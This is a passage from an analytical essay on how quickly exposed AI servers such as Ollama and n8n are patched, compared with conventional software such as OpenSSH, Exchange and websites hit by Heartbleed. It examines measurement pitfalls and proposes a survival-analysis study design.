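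| The developers' own 1.20.1 | nginx/1.20.1 | No | Not vulnerable |

A version match would flag all 7,242 services. If 80% of them had the backport, the same share as for OpenSSH in August 2020, only about 1,450 would be vulnerable. The measured unpatched share would be 100%, while the true share would be 20%.

Hou and colleagues warn that the older versions in their table, such as nginx 1.14.0 and Apache 2.4.29, may have known vulnerabilities "if not properly patched". That condition matters here because the headers with those two versions also end in "(ubuntu)", and Ubuntu backports security fixes to older versions without changing the upstream version number. AI programs such as Ollama mostly reach users directly from their developers, so backports should distort their version counts much less.

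### Comparing two programs on one machine

A scan that recorded the patch level of both the AI program and a conventional program on each machine could help explain why AI software is out of date. The same person usually looks after both, so differences in skill, budget or hosting company would mostly not affect the comparison.

| Conventional program | AI program | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
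| Patched | Patched | The operator maintains the whole machine |
| Patched | Unpatched | Updates reach the operating system but not the AI program |
| Unpatched | Patched | The operator cares mainly about the AI program |
| Unpatched | Unpatched | Nobody maintains the machine |

If the case in the second row were the most common, better ways of delivering AI updates would probably help more than further warnings. If the case in the last row were the most common, the problem would have little to do with AI.

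OpenSSH on Ubuntu would be a better choice than nginx for this test, because its banner shows the patch level. For each machine i, let Aᵢ be the number of days since the release of the oldest security fix missing from the AI program, and Cᵢ the same for OpenSSH, with zero if nothing is missing. The difference is

Dᵢ = Aᵢ − Cᵢ

If AI software stayed unpatched longer than the conventional server software on most of the same machines, it would mean that operators are slower to patch AI software. The comparison should count only missing security fixes, because Ollama's developers release new versions often.

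The comparison would still have weaknesses. An nginx header may come from a separate machine that forwards requests to the AI server. A home router can likewise send remote logins and AI requests to different computers behind one address. People who put a web server in front of their AI program may also be more careful than those who expose it directly.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the age of the web servers with that of the AI programs. Hou and colleagues did not make one, and their nine Ollama version numbers would have been far too few for it.

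### Software on 5.6 million websites

Demir, Urban and colleagues, in *Our (in)Secure Web* (2021), studied a much wider range of software. They used 18 monthly snapshots, from January 2019 to June 2020, of websites that Chrome users visit. They identified 246 programs and their versions on 5.6 million sites with an automated tool. They called a program outdated if a newer minor version or patch existed, but ignored major new versions because switching to one can take a lot of work.

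On average, 94% of the sites had at least one outdated program, and 47% had only outdated programs. Operators installed about 7% of the available updates each month. The average age of the software rose from 40 to 48 months over the 17 months between the first and last readings. It would have risen by 17 months if nobody had updated anything and the sites had stayed the same, so updates and new sites offset about half of the ageing.

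These figures aren't directly comparable with the much better result for OpenSSH, where 80% of servers were up to date, because the two studies measured different things. Demir and colleagues count a site as outdated if any one of its programs is, and many updates have nothing to do with security. West and Moore point out that Demir and colleagues also don't appear to have accounted for backports. The average age in their study is close to what West and Moore found for OpenSSH when West and Moore also ignored backports.

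Much of the software in the study runs in the visitor's browser, not on the server. In June 2020, 95% of the sites used a program with a known flaw, and most of them used jQuery, a library for interactive pages. One jQuery flaw published that April affected 3.98 million of the 4 million website addresses that used the library, or about 90% of all addresses in the June data. Backports can't explain a number that high. Developers usually have to replace jQuery by hand and check that the pages still work, as they do with React.

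Demir and colleagues found that operators installed small patches more often than larger updates. They assume that automatic updates play an important role, and mention that WordPress, a popular program for managing websites, can update itself. But they did not compare sites with automatic updates on to sites with them off.

The study's own example suggests that automatic updates have a limited effect. Six months after a WordPress flaw was published in December 2019, 0.31 million of 0.46 million WordPress sites (67%) still ran an affected version. However, the same table also gives totals of 0.46 million for Apache and PHP, which suggests an error. Automatic updates probably speed up patching, but this study doesn't establish by how much.

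### How long organisations take

Bitsight and Verizon, a US telecommunications company, measure how long organisations take to fix a flaw. This differs from the share of servers that remain unpatched, because an organisation may have many servers and finishes only when it has fixed them all.

Suppose each server has a half-life of 30 days, independently of the others. An organisation with one server has an even chance of being finished after 30 days. For one with ten servers, the median time t is given by

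(1 − 2^(−t/30))^10 = 0.5

which makes t about 117 days, although the individual servers are no slower.

Edwards examined 1.4 million organisations, excluding cloud and other service providers, that Bitsight scanned from outside in 2023. The scans checked for 7,772 flaws, including 195 on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. Organisations took a median of 174 days to fix the listed flaws and 621 days to fix the others.

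Part of that gap arises because the listed flaws were more severe. Nearly 60% of them had the highest severity rating, against 30% of the others. Organisations fixed listed flaws about 3.6 times as fast as unlisted ones overall, but 2.6 times as fast among flaws with the highest rating. For flaws of medium severity, the listing made almost no difference. Larger organisations generally finished sooner, despite probably having more servers, perhaps because they have staff and procedures for the task.

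The 174 days are counted from when Bitsight first detected the flaw at an organisation, so they do not measure patch lag either. For example, Bitsight began looking for one Microsoft Exchange flaw from 2020 only in September 2023. The data therefore exclude organisations that had patched it by then and the years that the others had already waited.

CISA's deadlines bind only US federal agencies. Edwards found that organisations overall made 40% of fixes on time. Federal agencies met the deadlines 63% more often than other organisations, a difference of about 15 percentage points on average. The legal obligation is a plausible reason, though agencies may also differ in other ways.

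Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives a much shorter median of 43 days for listed flaws. According to CyberScoop, the sample covered more than 13,000 organisations. They fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Because so few flaws were fixed, the 43-day median probably covers only completed repairs. Edwards used the Kaplan-Meier method, which keeps unfinished cases in the calculation. This difference in method alone could explain much of the gap between 43 and 174 days.

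Verizon seems to use the wrong baseline when it compares the 43 days with 32 days a year earlier. GreyNoise (2025), summarising the 2025 report, gives 32 days for edge devices, such as the equipment that connects remote workers to a company network, and 38 days for all listed flaws. If the 43 days cover all listed flaws, as the 26% does, repairs took five days longer than the year before, rather than the eleven that Verizon's comparison implies. Tenable (2025) analysed more than 160 million data points on 17 flaws in edge devices.

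The security company Qualys supplied data for Verizon's 2026 report. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports a median of nine days from detection to repair. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately, so a company that quickly patches a flaw on 99 machines and forgets the hundredth adds 99 fast repairs to the data.

| Source | Sample | What counts as one case | Median repair time |
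|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards | 1.4 million organisations, scanned from outside | One flaw at one organisation | 174 days (listed), 621 days (others) |
| Verizon, 2025 report | Data from Verizon's contributors | One listed flaw, fully fixed | 38 days, or 32 for edge devices |
| Verizon, 2026 report | More than 13,000 organisations | One listed flaw, fully fixed | 43 days |
| Abbasi | More than a billion Qualys records over four years | One listed flaw on one machine | 9 days |

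The samples differ as well. Bitsight scans organisations whether or not they are its customers, but can see only machines reachable from the internet. Edwards notes that other security companies' studies often cover only customers who have installed a particular scanning product. Those customers at least receive a list of their vulnerable machines, unlike the owner of a forgotten server.

Abbasi also gives a survival curve, measured from when CISA lists a flaw. In 2025, 35% of cases were still open after 28 days, up from 27% in 2024. Organisations had fixed 12% of cases before the listing. A constant repair rate would imply a half-life of 18 to 21 days, depending on whether the curve includes these early fixes. But the rate was not constant, and Abbasi describes a long tail of 9%, or about 47 million cases, with no sign of repair.

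Qualys sells software for managing such repairs, and Abbasi concludes that manual patching can no longer keep up. Abbasi cites an almost eightfold rise in total cases over four years, but that total also rises whenever CISA lists more flaws or Qualys gains customers. The increase from 27% to 35% is better evidence of a slowdown, since it doesn't depend directly on the number of cases.

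## How the AI and conventional patch records compare

Abbasi could plot a survival curve because Qualys sees the same machines repeatedly. Nobody has published such a curve for exposed AI servers. Apart from Shadowserver's two counts for n8n, the AI record consists of single counts. The table below lists the AI counts first, then the conventional cases.

| Flaw | Clock start | Time elapsed | Population | Still vulnerable | Scans |
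|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, CVE-2024-37032 (Probllama) | Fix, 8 May 2024 | About 21 months | 12,269 servers without a login | About 8% | One count |
| n8n, CVE-2026-21858 (Ni8mare) | Fix, 18 November 2025 | 54 days | Over 230,000 exposed instances | 59,559 (about 26%) | One scanner, two counts |
| n8n, any recent critical flaw | None | Snapshot, July 2026 | Hosts with a readable version | 76.1% | One count |
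| 21 language-model projects, any known flaw | None | Snapshot | 63,243 live services | 45.6% | One count |
| Ray, CVE-2023-48022 | No fix for two years | Not applicable | Unknown | Not measurable | None |
| Heartbleed, popular sites | Fix, 7 April 2014 | 58 days | HTTPS sites in the top million | 3.1% | One scanner, repeated |
| Heartbleed, whole internet | Fix, 7 April 2014 | 58 days | All HTTPS servers | 1.9% | One scanner, repeated |
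| Debian's weak keys | Disclosure, May 2008 | About 6 months | 751 servers vulnerable at first | 27% to 32% | One scanner, same servers |
| Exchange, 2021 flaws | Fix, 2 March 2021 | 20 days | Nearly 400,000 servers | About 30,000 (7.5%) | Repeated counts by Microsoft and RiskIQ |
| Exchange, CVE-2020-0688 | Fix, early 2020 | About 8 months | Exchange servers | 61% | One count |
| React2Shell | Disclosure, 3 December 2025 | 28 days | No total | About 90,300 addresses | One scanner, repeated |

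The 26% for n8n is accurate only if the total number of instances stayed the same between the two counts. MLflow, ComfyUI, Langflow and Flowise are missing because no published scan shows how many of their exposed servers lack a particular fix.

Few of these cases can fairly be compared:

| Pair | Fair comparison? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed on popular sites and on all servers | Yes | Same flaw, scanner and dates |
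| The two Exchange cases | Partly | Same software, but different scanners and measures |
| Ni8mare and React2Shell | Partly | Same scanner, five weeks apart, but it may have changed its method |
| Probllama and Heartbleed | No | Different populations, intervals and denominators |
| The 21 projects and any single flaw | No | The 45.6% has no starting date |

The only fully fair comparison includes no AI software. The closest match between AI and conventional software is Ni8mare, the n8n vulnerability, and React2Shell. Just after disclosure, the half-life was unexpectedly shorter for n8n, at 2.4 days compared with about 11 days for React2Shell. But a correction to Shadowserver's scan may explain much of the n8n drop, so the difference isn't good evidence that AI software is patched faster.

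### Why 8% and 3% do not give a ratio

About 8% of open Ollama servers were still vulnerable to Probllama 21 months after the fix, while about 3% of popular HTTPS sites were still vulnerable to Heartbleed after two months. This difference does not necessarily mean that Ollama's operators were many times slower to patch.

The two percentages have different denominators. Many of the popular sites never had Heartbleed. Among those that did, between 6% and 13% were still vulnerable after 58 days, depending on the estimate of how many had the flaw at first. For Ollama, the denominator includes every open server in February 2026, and many of them must have been set up after the fix. These newer servers lower the vulnerable share even if nobody upgrades.

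No one knows how many Ollama servers were vulnerable at the start. If there were 10,000, the half-life is about six months, but if there were just over 1,000, the number has hardly declined.

The length of the interval matters too. Take again the example in which 90% of vulnerable servers have a half-life of 2 days and the rest 100 days. Fitting a single half-life to the start and end of the period gives very different results:

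| Time since the fix | Still vulnerable | Fitted half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 58 days | 6.7% | 15 days |
| 640 days (21 months) | 0.12% | 66 days |

The operators are the same in both rows, but they look more than four times as slow in the longer study because it includes more of the slow phase.

The two populations also have different kinds of operators. Ten days after Heartbleed became public, Sucuri's *HeartBleed in the Wild* found no vulnerable sites among the 1,000 most popular, many of which have professional staff. LeakIX counted anyone who had left Ollama open without a login.

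Counting all servers can also give a lower vulnerable share than counting only popular sites. On 9 April 2014, 11.5% of popular HTTPS sites had Heartbleed, compared with 6.0% of all HTTPS servers, presumably because more of the popular sites used a version of OpenSSL recent enough to have the flaw. Patching speeds were similar from then until 4 June, with half-lives of about 30 days for popular sites and 34 days for all servers.

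### Is AI software patched more slowly?

The most direct comparison comes from Tenable's *Who's Afraid of AI Risk in Cloud Environments?* (2025). It found a critical vulnerability on 70% of cloud workloads (machines or containers) with AI software installed, compared with 50% of those without. The data covered two years and included systems in production use at Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Tenable singles out CVE-2023-38545, a flaw that was still unpatched on some AI workloads more than a year after the CVE was published. The flaw is in curl, a general-purpose program for transferring data, so its presence doesn't show that the AI software itself was out of date.

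AI workloads may simply have more software installed. If each package independently has the same chance q of a critical flaw, a workload with n packages has at least one with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n

To raise this from 50% to 70%, the number of packages must grow by a factor of

ln 0.3 / ln 0.5 ≈ 1.74

So if AI workloads had 74% more packages, that alone would explain the gap, even if their operators were equally careful. The independence assumption is unrealistic, but the example shows why the two percentages can't establish whether people who run AI workloads patch more slowly. If the package counts were similar, Tenable's result would suggest that these people are slower to patch everything, including curl.

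High unpatched shares, such as the 76% for n8n, are weaker evidence because they depend on how recently the last flaw was fixed. Unpatched shares also vary greatly among AI programs, so a high share for one program doesn't describe AI software in general. In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, 68% of Ollama services had a known flaw, compared with about 4% of Langflow services (40 of 987) and none of the 317 services running TensorBoard, a tool for viewing training results.

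There is also a good case that AI software is no worse patched than other self-hosted software. Eight months after the fix for CVE-2020-0688, 61% of Exchange servers still lacked it. In Edwards's study, organisations took a median of 621 days to fix flaws not on CISA's list. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* found that 82% of organisations run cloud workloads with critical flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

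As with Heartbleed, some operators of medical imaging servers reacted quickly to new flaws while others did nothing. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) reports repeated internet scans of exposed servers that use DICOM, a protocol through which many hospitals exchange medical images. None of the servers examined required a login at the protocol level. Among the servers that stayed reachable, 87 showed signs of an update, most often to a release issued after a new flaw was disclosed. The researchers saw no such updates among servers running releases below 3.6.7, although a flaw in those releases had been public since 2022. About 700 servers ran these old releases.

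The median n8n server was also only about four months behind the newest release in July 2026, while the average age of software on the websites in Demir and colleagues' study was 48 months. The comparison is biased against the websites, because very old installations raise an average and many AI tools haven't existed long enough to be four years out of date.

The evidence so far supports only the claim that many exposed AI servers are unpatched, as are many conventional ones. To find out whether AI software lags, someone would have to measure how fast a known group of AI servers upgrades and compare it with a similar group of conventional servers. To conclude that it doesn't lag, they would also need a margin of error small enough to rule out an important difference.

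### Possible causes

Even without a proven difference, some features of AI software could plausibly slow patching. The best-documented one is how updates reach the server.

Many Ubuntu servers probably install OpenSSH fixes automatically, given the surges in upgrades that West and Moore observed. Zondex's *OpenSSH Product Deployment Statistics*, an undated list of the most common versions, is consistent with this. It includes three Ubuntu revisions of OpenSSH 9.6p1, which run on a total of 24.9 million hosts, and 90% of those hosts run one of the two newest of these revisions. In Malware Patrol's Ollama sample, by contrast, the five most common releases together ran on less than half of the servers. This difference is partly because Ollama's developers release new versions more often and the OpenSSH list leaves out rarer revisions.

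Ollama's update process depends on how someone installed it:

| Installation | How a new release reaches the machine |
|---|---|
| macOS or Windows app | The app downloads it, and the user restarts the app |
| Stand-alone Mac program | The user downloads it |
| Homebrew, a package manager for Mac | The user runs an upgrade command |
| Linux script | The user runs the script again |
| Docker | The user downloads a new image and replaces the container |

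The first and fourth rows come from Ollama's documentation. The developers explained in a GitHub discussion that the stand-alone Mac program leaves out the automatic updater for people who want to manage upgrades themselves. The Homebrew command comes from Serverman's guide to updating Ollama.

Automatic updates therefore exist mainly on systems where they do little to help exposed servers. Most rented servers run Linux, and four hosting companies (Amazon, Hetzner, OVH and Contabo) accounted for 4,097 of the open servers in LeakIX's count, or about a third. On Windows, *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) advised users in May 2026 to disable automatic updates because Ollama's Windows updater itself had unpatched flaws. Anyone who followed that advice then had to install later fixes by hand.

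Similarly, many Python tools don't update themselves. An operator who installs MLflow or Ray with pip, Python's package installer, gets a new release only by running pip again. The "latest" label that some projects give their newest container image can be misleading. It determines which image Docker downloads next, but a container that is already running stays on its old release.

These mechanisms are real, but how much they matter is conjecture. Nobody has compared the unpatched share of Ollama servers installed by script with that of servers installed another way. Outside scans also can't detect whether a company runs its own program to update every container each night.

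Frequent releases could slow patching or speed it up. Ollama went from version 0.17.1 to 0.23.2 in 71 days, between 25 February and 7 May 2026, according to NewMaxx. Operators may postpone upgrades if they expect one to break something, which would fit Demir and colleagues' finding that website operators installed small patches more often than larger updates. But frequent releases with new models also give people more reasons to upgrade. No study has measured which effect is stronger for AI tools.

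Abandoned servers are another likely cause. Tailscale, which sells private networking software, reports that around 80% of the exposed Ollama servers in Cisco's 2025 study had no models available. A server without models is of little use to its owner, so many may have been forgotten experiments. Others may have been decoys or new installations, or strangers may have deleted their models, which anyone can do on an open server.

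It is less clear how many exposed servers belong to hobbyists. LeakIX argues that its results don't reflect hobby setups on home networks, because so many of the servers are at hosting companies. But hobbyists also rent servers, and Cornelißen reminds companies to look for rented machines that somebody set up "just for testing". When SentinelLABS grouped its Ollama hosts by type of provider, large cloud companies and telecom or home networks each had 32%, and another 16% had no label. These categories don't show why the owners run the servers.

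### Upgrading or closing access

Upgrading a server may seem pointless if anyone can use it without a password. Sysdig, a security company, describes an attacker who used somebody else's open Ollama server, without needing a software flaw, to run the language model behind a hacking tool. Such servers are common. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of them behind a web login.

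Strangers can also cost the owner money on a fully patched server. According to Cornelißen, 79% of the open Ollama servers in Rapid7's scan listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's paid cloud service. If the owner has signed in on that server, a stranger could use the owner's account. Rapid7 did not test how many owners had signed in.

A new flaw can still add a lot of harm, as Probllama and Bleeding Llama did. LeakIX points out that without a login, anyone on the internet will be able to exploit every future flaw in Ollama. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes a similar case in which attackers targeted LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different language models. They collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency.

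How much an upgrade helps an open server depends on what the program already lets strangers do:

| Open server | What a stranger can do by design | What a flaw can add |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Use, download and delete models | Control of the machine, or access to its memory |
| MLflow | View and change training records | Access to files and cloud credentials |
| ComfyUI with risky add-ons | Run code | Little |
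| Ray without a login | Run any program on the cluster | Little |

The objection is right about Ray and wrong about Ollama.

Closing access usually protects a server from more attacks than a single upgrade. An operator who blocked strangers from Ollama in May 2024 would have kept them from exploiting either Probllama or Bleeding Llama, while one who left the server open and upgraded to 0.1.34 would have needed another upgrade in 2026 for Bleeding Llama. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw in Ollama AI server* recommends patching directly exposed servers immediately and protected servers less urgently.

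Software behind a login or firewall still needs upgrades. People with legitimate access may be able to exploit a flaw, and one flaw in MLflow was that its login didn't protect some functions.

Operators can also believe they have closed a server when they haven't. Docker sends traffic around ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, so a ufw rule doesn't block a port published by Docker. Cornelißen recommends publishing Ollama's port only on the local address, 127.0.0.1.

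Developers could make closed access the default. According to LeakIX, users have been asking for Ollama to include a login since October 2023, but in September 2024 Ollama's founder rejected working code for one and recommended a separate proxy program instead. In 2016, the database Redis began refusing outside connections unless the operator explicitly allowed them.

Closing access to a server complicates a study of patch lag, because the server disappears from the scan even though its operator may have done the safest thing available.

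### A fair test

A study could find out whether AI software lags by following two groups of servers from the same starting point. Przymus and colleagues cite an earlier study that used survival analysis to track how patches reached 8.4 million machines over five years, so the method is well established. For exposed AI servers, the main requirements would be:

- One scanner checks both groups every week, with the same rules for removing decoys and an unchanged list of affected versions.
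- Each group consists of the servers that were vulnerable and visible on the day of the fix release. Later arrivals go into a separate group.
- The researchers match AI servers with conventional ones by hosting type and installation date.
- The two flaws have similar severity, publicity and known attacks.
- The scanner records upgrades, disappearances and new logins separately.

Outsiders can't see when a server was installed, but the date the scanner first detected it is a reasonable substitute. The researchers could recognise machines that change address by their SSH host keys, which usually stay the same. This would fail for machines that were copied from the same image and share a key.

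Some AI programs would be hard to include because their version numbers are irregular. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out that llama.cpp, which Ollama is partly based on, labels its releases with build numbers such as b7824, and that other projects have development versions that don't follow the usual numbering. A scanner designed for ordinary version numbers can misclassify these. The researchers should either build a list of releases by hand or choose a program with regular numbering.

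An invented result after six months shows why disappearances need their own row:

| | AI program | Conventional program |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Upgraded | 250 | 500 |
| Disappeared | 450 | 100 |
| Still vulnerable and visible | 300 | 400 |

Operators of the AI program upgraded only half as many servers as operators of the conventional program did. The number of vulnerable servers still fell faster for the AI program, with a half-life of 3.5 months compared with 4.5 months, so that number alone makes the AI program appear to do better.

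To follow both outcomes over time, let nᵢ be the number of servers still vulnerable and visible just before scan i, and let uᵢ and gᵢ be the numbers that have upgraded or gone by that scan. If S(tᵢ₋₁) is the share still vulnerable and visible after the previous scan, then the shares that have upgraded (U) and gone (G) by time t are

U(t) = Σ S(tᵢ₋₁) · uᵢ / nᵢ

G(t) = Σ S(tᵢ₋₁) · gᵢ / nᵢ

U, G and S add up to one at every date. Unlike the Kaplan-Meier estimate, this calculation doesn't assume that the vanished servers would have upgraded at the same pace as the others.

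The number of servers shouldn't be an obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% upgraded, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.5 · 0.5 + 0.6 · 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

servers with independent operators. The real number would have to be larger because one hosting company may manage hundreds of servers, but LeakIX found over 12,000 open Ollama servers. Shadowserver already scans for serious flaws in many kinds of popular software, so it could cover both groups.

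A third group would help identify the cause. Researchers could compare an AI program installed by script, a conventional program installed the same way, and a conventional program that Ubuntu updates. If both script-installed programs lag equally behind the one from Ubuntu, the cause is probably how updates are delivered rather than anything specific to AI. If the AI program lags behind both, the researchers would have to look at its operators or its releases.

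The scanner also has to start recording versions before the fix comes out. After a silent fix like the one for Bleeding Llama, researchers who start when the CVE appears will have missed the first two months after the fix.
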